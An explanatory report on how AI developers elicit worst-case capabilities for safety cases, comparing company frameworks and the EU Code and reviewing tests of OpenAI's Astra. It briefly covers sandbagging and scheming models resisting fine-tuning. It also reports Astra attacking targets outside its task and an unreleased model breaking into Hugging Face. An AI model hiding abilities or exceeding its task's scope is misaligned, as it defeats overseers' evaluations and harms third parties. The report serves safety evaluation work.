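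*Safety Cases* describes two ways to deal with future improvements, monitoring and forecasting. Monitoring requires secure weights, so a developer that releases its weights has to rely on a forecast. In the example, the three-year release passes only if the forecast gain is below a third of a point a month (12 ÷ 36).

Theft has the same effect as a release, and the developer may not find out about it. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights before the next test, and a thief could keep improving the model for three years, the developer can't be more than 95% confident in the bound, however good its elicitation was.

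### The 2024 cyber safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have long used safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a hypothetical AI model. Its template is an inability argument, which tries to show that the model is too weak to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks even without safeguards.

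They divide attacks into known types, which the developer can test for, and novel types, which it can only watch for after release. For the known types, the developer lists possible attackers, methods and targets, and tests at least the easiest ways of causing harm. The attackers range from a novice with up to $1,000 and several weeks to a state that spends $10 million to $1 billion and several years on one operation.

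The template's example is a technically skilled person who knows little about cybersecurity and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model must not make this person as capable as the next attacker up, a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of experience. The developer tests this by running the model on capture-the-flag exercises and comparing its score with the score an apprentice would get.

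A low score counts as evidence only if the evaluators elicited the model's ability properly. Goemans and colleagues break this condition down into three claims:

- The evaluators did at least as much as the attacker could foreseeably do. Limited elicitation may be enough for a weak attacker. For the strongest, evaluators should use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They should ideally continue until they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.
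- The model was not sandbagging. The evidence for this comes from supervised fine-tuning, and from checking that ability rises smoothly from smaller models to larger ones.
- These are the only important ways in which elicitation can fall short. The template leaves this as an assumption without evidence.

The last claim is weaker than it looks, because a method that nobody could have foreseen falls under neither of the other two headings, yet an attacker may use it as soon as somebody invents it.

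The template also lists objections to its own argument, called defeaters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of eight objections was to hold. They asked 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts from different fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds.

| Objection | Estimated probability that it holds |
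|---|---|
| Novel attacks could cause harm faster than monitoring can catch them | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Some methods of attack stay secret, so the developer's list is incomplete | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose tasks the model does badly | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| Some people keep their improvements to models secret | 62% |
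| Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators | 73% |
| A scheming model could resist fine-tuning | 19% |

The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but that shows only that copies of one model give similar estimates. Barrett and colleagues also expect that developers would remove or reduce most of these objections in a real safety case. The low figure for resistance to fine-tuning fits later experiments, in which supervised fine-tuning usually undid underperformance that researchers had trained into a model.

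Goemans and colleagues propose setting the threshold conservatively to account for secret improvements and better training data. A lower threshold has the same effect as a larger margin, so the developer still has to guess how much the attacker's secret methods could add. This guess is feasible when the attacker is a novice with $1,000, who mostly depends on what others publish, but much harder when the attacker is a state.

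An argument with many necessary parts also needs very strong evidence for each. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the case with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 48%.

Several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of holding, both would fail only 4% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve in elicitation, because two red teams that read the same research will tend to miss the same methods.

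*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will depend on inability arguments, but that developers will eventually have to argue that nobody will use a dangerous ability to cause unacceptable harm. For a hosted model, they can do this by showing that the safeguards work. A developer that releases the weights gives up most of those safeguards, so it needs an inability argument much more.

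### How much elicitation is enough

In April 2025, Google DeepMind said it aims to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. It also considered requiring the developer to put in more effort than the attacker, after adjusting for quality, but judged this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. It added that a score can always be raised further, and left open how much elicitation is appropriate.

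Extra elicitation is worth doing only if it could change the decision. If a model has already scored 65 against a threshold of 60, the developer knows the model needs stronger protection and should spend the money on that. If a model fails even the easiest tasks, another month of elicitation probably won't change the decision. In the worked example, however, the total was 57, so three more points would reverse the result.

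Cautious assumptions also compound. If an analyst doubles each of four factors to be safe and then multiplies them, the final estimate is 16 times too high. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer can reduce this excess by doing more work on the threat model. Its main argument assumes that a novice attacker benefits from a constant number of queries a day, set at an upper bound. A less cautious version would divide the attacker's project into stages and estimate the number for each.

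Matching the attacker's effort isn't enough to set an upper bound. If two equally good teams search separately for the highest score, each has an even chance of getting the better result. Against ten such attackers, the evaluators' chance of having the best result falls to one in 11. A developer that only matches its attackers therefore needs to add a margin to its evaluators' score or be able to withdraw the model quickly.

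The stricter rule is easier to justify when the harm is severe. Suppose an extra $1 million of elicitation would reduce the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model from 2% to 1%. The spending is worthwhile if the expected harm from such a mistake exceeds $100 million, and an engineered pandemic would cost far more than that. The rule is also easier to justify for releases that the developer can't reverse, because a mistake found by later testing couldn't be corrected.

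Google DeepMind's position is reasonable for a hosted model well below the threshold, but much less convincing for an openly released model close to it.

### Attackers with unlimited resources

If the threat model sets no limit on the attacker's resources, every model fails the test. Someone with unlimited computing power, data and staff could take even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and continue training it until it exceeded any capability threshold. They could also train a new model from scratch. The test would then give the same result for dangerous and harmless models, so it couldn't help developers decide which ones to release.

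A developer therefore has to ask how much the model adds to what attackers could do anyway, and how many of them are likely to try. For one kind of attacker, a rough estimate of the extra successful attacks in a given period is

N × q × (s₁ − s₀)

where N is the number of attackers of that kind, q is the probability that each makes an attempt, s₁ is their chance of success with the model and s₀ is their chance with the tools they already have. The figures in this table are invented.

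| Attacker | Number | Chance that each tries | Success without the model | Success with the model | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.0005 |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 1% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.0010 |
| States | 5 | 0.1% | 60% | 70% | 0.0005 |

The model helps the states by far the most, but they account for only a quarter of the extra risk because they rarely attempt this kind of attack. Criminal groups account for half, although the model barely improves their chances of success. A developer that tested only against the strongest attacker would therefore miss most of the extra risk.

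The total is 0.002, or about a 0.2% chance of one extra successful attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. METR, for example, suggests that each company should impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole existence, which might mean less than 0.1% over the next few increases in scale. If a successful attack in the table would be a catastrophe, the model exceeds the 0.1% limit.

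The result also depends on what else is available. If another model already gives the criminal groups a 1.2% chance of success, the new model adds no risk from them, and the total added risk falls to 0.1%. This can be a sound reason to release a model, though small increases can add up over many releases.

Attackers can also share what they make. If one of the criminal groups fine-tuned the model for the attack and published the result, the novices might succeed 1% of the time instead of 0.06%. The extra risk from novices alone would then be about 1%, five times the original total for all three kinds of attacker.

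## What company frameworks and public rules require of elicitation

An upper bound on a model's ability depends on which attacker the developer assumes, how hard its testers try and how much margin it adds. The developers of the leading models make most of these choices themselves, in safety frameworks that they write and can change. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. In July 2025 the European Union added a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

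| Text | Attacker | Techniques | Margin | If the company cannot rule out danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced groups that may jailbreak or steal the model | No safety training, basic fine-tuning at least, other methods a realistic attacker could use | Headroom of no stated size | It treats the threshold as crossed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | From small teams to leading states, depending on the threshold | None specified | None specified | No fixed rule; it explains why the benefits justify the risk |
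| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | In biology, novices at one threshold and experts at the next | Best settings and scaffolds, almost no refusals, fine-tuning if it will release the weights | Allowance of no stated size | An internal group decides, and can ask for deeper tests |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Mostly attackers with limited resources | Scaffolds and other additions | An alert below the dangerous level | It analyses the risk and plans a response |
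| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Whoever might misuse the model in the scenario under study | State of the art, including fine-tuning | Required, but of no stated size | It holds back or restricts the model until the risk is acceptable |

### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. At the time, all of its models ran under the second level, ASL-2. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start.

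Anthropic required a full assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation, so a fourfold increase means an improvement equal to that from using four times the computation. The second trigger was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no way to measure how much elicitation had improved.

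Anthropic informally estimates in a footnote that post-training enhancements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year from 2018 to 2024. Over six months that is a factor of about 1.7 (√3), so a model just short of both triggers could have advanced almost sevenfold since its last assessment (4 × 1.7 ≈ 6.9). The 2023 version of the policy had a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the dangerous level. At the same rate of progress, a model could have advanced by a factor of only about 5.3 between tests (4 × 3^¼), which is within the buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval and dropped the sixfold buffer, along with a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

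Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", instead of keeping a numerical buffer. This requirement covers the gains the company expects, but not a sudden jump that nobody foresaw. Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, so the requirement doesn't cover a state's own secret methods.

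To make its case, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. It had to identify the most likely and most serious threat models, and argue convincingly that it was not leaving out any that carried substantial risk.
2. It had to find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores came from the model and not from the design of the test.
3. It had to demonstrate that researchers, with enough resources to represent realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from the model.
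4. It had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next assessment.

Under the third requirement, testers had to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible and therefore use models without safety training. This avoids the error of testing a model with its safety training in place, which gave the released gpt-oss a score of zero on OpenAI's long-answer biology test. But the rule required only enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. Testers also had to consider what scaffolds, expert prompts and further fine-tuning might add, but they did not have to try them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on dangerous subjects, but a team could have met the letter of the rule without doing so.

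The headroom was meant in particular to cover the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, or steal it in the months after the test and improve it. Anthropic conceded that estimating these future gains was very difficult and did not say how large the headroom should be.

### Who had to prove what

The strongest part of version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic would then apply the ASL-3 protections and test whether the model needed the next level up. It expected there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably near the threshold but the risk could not be ruled out.

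If the stronger protections were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for the dangerous subject. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

This default helps only if the company sets a high standard for its own evidence. Weak elicitation produces low scores, which make it easier to argue that a model is below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy.

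Anthropic gave even less detail on how to test the safeguards. A red team had to show that attackers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but the policy did not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. Anthropic explained that the right pass mark depends on how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. It also warned that a model with openly released weights might never be able to pass.

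Anthropic did not require its ASL-3 security measures to stop states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not help these attackers much. The protection against theft therefore depended on a second round of elicitation. If testers underestimated what a state could do with the model, Anthropic would miss the danger and protect the weights too weakly.

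### What version 3.4 leaves open

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This version no longer contains the elicitation requirement or the triggers of fourfold compute and six months. It mentions elicitation only in the change log, in the entry about the rules Anthropic dropped in 2024.

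In their place, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It is more explicit than before about the attackers this argument has to cover:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individual users and relatively small teams.
- For new weapons of this kind, they are well-resourced groups, for example a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.
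- For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, they include users backed by the most powerful states, and the developer's own staff up to the chief executive.

At the two higher levels, the argument must cover attackers who alter stolen weights. A developer could hardly make that argument without finding out what such attackers would get from the model, so elicitation still matters even though Anthropic no longer describes it. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments.

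Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its evaluations, its safeguards and its estimate of the remaining risk. This schedule may lead to retests at least as often as the old six-month trigger did. Between reports, the company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It does not have to publish one when somebody discovers a much better way to use an existing model.

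The consequences are also looser, because a failure to rule out danger no longer triggers stronger protections automatically. Instead, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risk. If an important part of its case is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving AI that could automate top research teams: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

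Outside reviewers could make up for some of the missing detail. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and it asks them to publish their view of the report's reasoning. But it requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also request one.

### OpenAI's lower bound

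The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two capability levels. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. It had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development at that level until it had.

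OpenAI's tests are supposed to approximate the full capability that the attacker in the threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions. They adjust the effort to the attacker's expected access, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. It isn't clear from the framework whether testers must also allow for a thief fine-tuning a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

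OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation, however thorough, as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and methods keep improving. This is the right way to interpret a best score, but its practical consequence is unclear because OpenAI promises to incorporate the uncertainty into its assessments without explaining how.

The margin could come from the score that triggers an alarm. OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores, called indicative thresholds, which signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model stays below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High capability and recommend no further action. In the earlier worked example, the stand-in attacker scored 40 and the dangerous level was 60. The framework has no rule for choosing between an indicative threshold of 35, which would have flagged that model, and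 one of 55, which would not have.

OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval for retests. OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. It also retests after a significant change in how it offers a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. But if outsiders publish a better scaffold for an unchanged model, OpenAI promises only to keep track of new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

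When a model sandbags, OpenAI suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it hadn't sandbagged. The second option is difficult because testers can't easily tell how much ability a model is hiding, as the AI Security Institute's auditing games showed.

In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law on advanced AI and the EU Code. It repeats the lower-bound wording and adds that OpenAI includes appropriate safety margins when it decides whether to accept a risk. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

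The newer document also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's version 2.2 has the same default, but OpenAI cites it only as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to repeat it. OpenAI does commit to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which may be more useful. If it listed a better scaffold or a tenfold fall in the price of tokens among those conditions, other people could see when the assessment no longer held.

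### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical level, the upper level of the April 2025 framework, in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

Between those dates, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework, partly in response to an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the change as a rewrite prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the milder word "evolve". The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security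 during training and deployment, and none deals with elicitation.

The new security rules affect elicitation because they cover evaluations as well as training. A thorough hacking test uses a model that rarely refuses and gives it good tools and a large budget, which also makes the test dangerous if the model gets out. In August, OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met the stricter security standard. It also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the workloads being monitored. A company that follows both sets of rules will therefore need more time and money for the same amount of elicitation.

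No new version of the framework appears to have come out by the end of November 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before continuing a large training run, and OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review required before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

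OpenAI has also proposed ability limits for several companies to share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass such a limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text y of n tokens that follows a prompt x, it is

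perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity.

A tester can measure perplexity just by running the weights over a fixed text, so refusals and poor scaffolds can't distort the result. For the same reason, perplexity doesn't measure what an attacker gains from a better scaffold, longer reasoning or repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, but its perplexity would have stayed the same.

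InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is difficult to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Limits based mainly on perplexity would control how well companies train their models, but would miss much of the difference between what a model does in an ordinary test and what a determined attacker can get it to do.

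### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds in a margin by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, so that a model should not reach that level before the next round of tests. Testers give the model scaffolds and other additions to approximate the systems people will probably build with it. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and plans a response. The 2024 version aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 revisions dropped these figures and call for regular testing instead.

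The framework does not specify how hard testers should try. The company's aim of matching a motivated bad actor is stated in a separate paper by Shah and colleagues.

Of the texts in the table, the EU Code has the most demanding wording on elicitation. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both underestimates of the model's capabilities and deception by the model, including sandbagging. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to the scaffold, tools and computing power. At a minimum, testers have to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, as well as the tools and scaffolds the model will have in normal use.

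Matching the attacker's elicitation still leaves a considerable risk of underestimating the model's abilities, so the Code's additional requirement of a safety margin is important. The margin must allow for poor elicitation, gains in ability after the assessment, and attackers who get round the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

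The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and "state of the art" is only as demanding as current practice. The standard will rise when one company publishes a better method, without a change to the rule. But if every company limited its tests to 2.5 million tokens, that limit could pass as the state of the art while attackers used 50 million, and regulators would need independent testers to discover the gap.

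### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act leaves elicitation to the companies. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk. The act does not specify which elicitation techniques to use, which attacker the testing should match, or how much safety margin to leave. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so any commitment it makes in the framework about fine-tuning or scaffolds becomes a legal obligation.

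This gives a company a reason to make fewer specific promises, or to put them in a different document. OpenAI says its governance framework meets baseline legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, which may go further. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. So far, OpenAI's legal document is no weaker on elicitation as a result of the separation, since both of its frameworks contain the lower-bound wording.

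New York came closer to regulating elicitation itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to describe how they test whether people could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increase the risk of critical harm. These changes correspond closely to fine-tuning, larger token budgets and scaffolds, although the bill did not use the word "elicitation". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, having agreed on amendments that made it much more like California's law.

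### How specific the rules should be

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues try to measure how much these frameworks commit companies to. One of their criteria is whether a company justifies its elicitation as thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. The 75% score mentioned earlier was for this criterion. A framework with no elicitation requirement should score badly on it.

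The study grades companies' written policies, not their testing. For example, OpenAI's framework only briefly mentions fine-tuning models before releasing their weights, but Wallace and colleagues ran a long series of training experiments on gpt-oss to simulate an attacker with a seven-figure budget. A company with a detailed policy and careless testers could still get a higher grade than one that tests carefully but writes little. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they can't reflect its current policy. They are still useful for finding out what outsiders can hold a company to.

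Anthropic gave several reasons for moving away from specific rules in 2024. New research made specific methods obsolete, and the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones. Anthropic also thought the science was too immature to support a precise buffer.

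Later experience supports part of this. Agents can now make good use of far more tokens than METR's could in 2024, so a rule from that year that fixed the token budget would have led to serious underestimates by 2026. A rule that sets aside 1% of compute instead grows with the company's spending. An auditor can check the amount and at least tell if a company has hardly tried, though the rule doesn't guarantee good elicitation.

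Critics argue that flexible wording often commits a company to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the April 2025 version, calls the new text clearly better than the old one but underspecified and "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It also says the framework is not much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The same objection applies to the framework's elicitation rules. OpenAI promises to take uncertainty into account, but it could keep that promise by adding a margin of either one point or twenty.

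Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its 2026 policy, noting that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate. The yearly outside review that Anthropic already commissions checks only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a risk report on time without judging whether its testers had tried hard enough.

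The case for flexibility is much stronger for elicitation techniques than for disclosure. A company can promise to publish the hours, tokens and fine-tuning behind each score, and the margin it added, without knowing what next year's best scaffold will be. Outsiders could then compare that effort with the effort the threat model assumes of an attacker. Some details would have to stay private for security reasons, but publishing the total hours would reveal little about how to build a weapon.

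How a company responds when it cannot rule out danger depends only partly on elicitation. Anthropic attributes its move away from unilateral commitments mainly to competition, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Better elicitation wouldn't address that problem, but a rule binding every leading developer could. The old default, which required stronger protections whenever a company couldn't rule out danger, would also have become more burdensome over time. As models approach the thresholds, danger becomes harder to rule out with any amount of testing, so more models would need those protections.

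## How worst-case testing was done on recent models

Much of what outsiders know about a company's testing comes from its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of several versions of Astra and tests by outside groups. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability, and the non-profit SecureBio tested its abilities in biology. AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether Astra would do harmful things that nobody had asked for.

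| Tester and subject | Version of Astra | Tools and limits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Version with refusals, and a helpful-only version for the upper level | Varied by test | High, but not Critical |
| OpenAI's experts, hacking | Not specified | Web access, up to 64 helper agents, runs of 12 to 41 hours | Critical |
| Irregular, hacking | Not specified | No public internet | Large gain, but no success against fully hardened targets |
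| SecureBio, biology | Pre-release and helpful-only, filters off | Time and computing limits on some tasks | New highs on several tests, but not on all |
| Apollo, deception | Near-final | Three days | Low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence |
| AISI, unrequested attacks | Pre-release, filters off | Simulated tools | Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task |

OpenAI again describes its ability results as a lower bound and says that fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more ability. Its tests of gpt-oss had included fine-tuning, but the elicitation methods it mentions for Astra are mainly scaffolds and prompts. That is reasonable for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but the results are weaker evidence of what a thief could do with the weights.

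### Refused questions counted as correct

Astra often refused biology questions, so OpenAI calculated each score twice, once counting refusals as failures and once counting them as correct answers. The second score is a cautious upper limit for that test.

| Test | Alert score for High | Refusals as failures | Refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
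| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The choice changes the result only on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. It needed ten more correct answers to reach the alert score, and it probably could have got them from the 16 questions it refused, since it was right on 38 of the 44 it answered. OpenAI already treated Astra as High in biology, so a more exact score would not have changed the decision.

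For the Critical level, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version, because its ordinary models refuse much of the work. Removing refusals did not always raise scores. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, both below the alert score of 0.60. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is the right choice for a worst-case estimate.

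### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It announced the finding the next day and tightened security without waiting for proof.

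Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on it was at most 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

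The expert-led tests came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and told its experts to supervise for safety without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

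OpenAI announced on 1 September that the evidence taken together put Astra at the Critical level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a similar jump in ability but does not reach the same conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Those seven failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each such challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time ((2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06).

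OpenAI's case also has a gap, because the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes two. It doesn't say how many targets its experts tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Still, Astra had done the hard part twice without expert guidance, and the tests gave only a lower bound on its capability, so it was safer to risk overrating the model by treating it as Critical than to risk underrating it.

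### Restricted access

OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation with stronger safeguards, but limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Vetted security professionals would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

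OpenAI reports that Astra, when asked to write code demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, completed 2.4% of tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Because of the safeguards, a tester who used only the standard product would miss most of this ability. An attacker who took over a vetted customer's account might gain access to it, so OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires extra account security from individual members. Daybreak Blue still blocks the most dangerous work, and even with this access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

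### A harder test in December

Three months after the release, AISI elicited stronger performance from the same model. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model solved it, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would.

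| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The largest budget in AISI's earlier tests of narrow hacking tasks was 50 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that limit, at least half of these successes would have counted as failures.

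Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models had no safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI also made the test harder than it could have been by turning the internet off and giving the models no human help, and it thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results.

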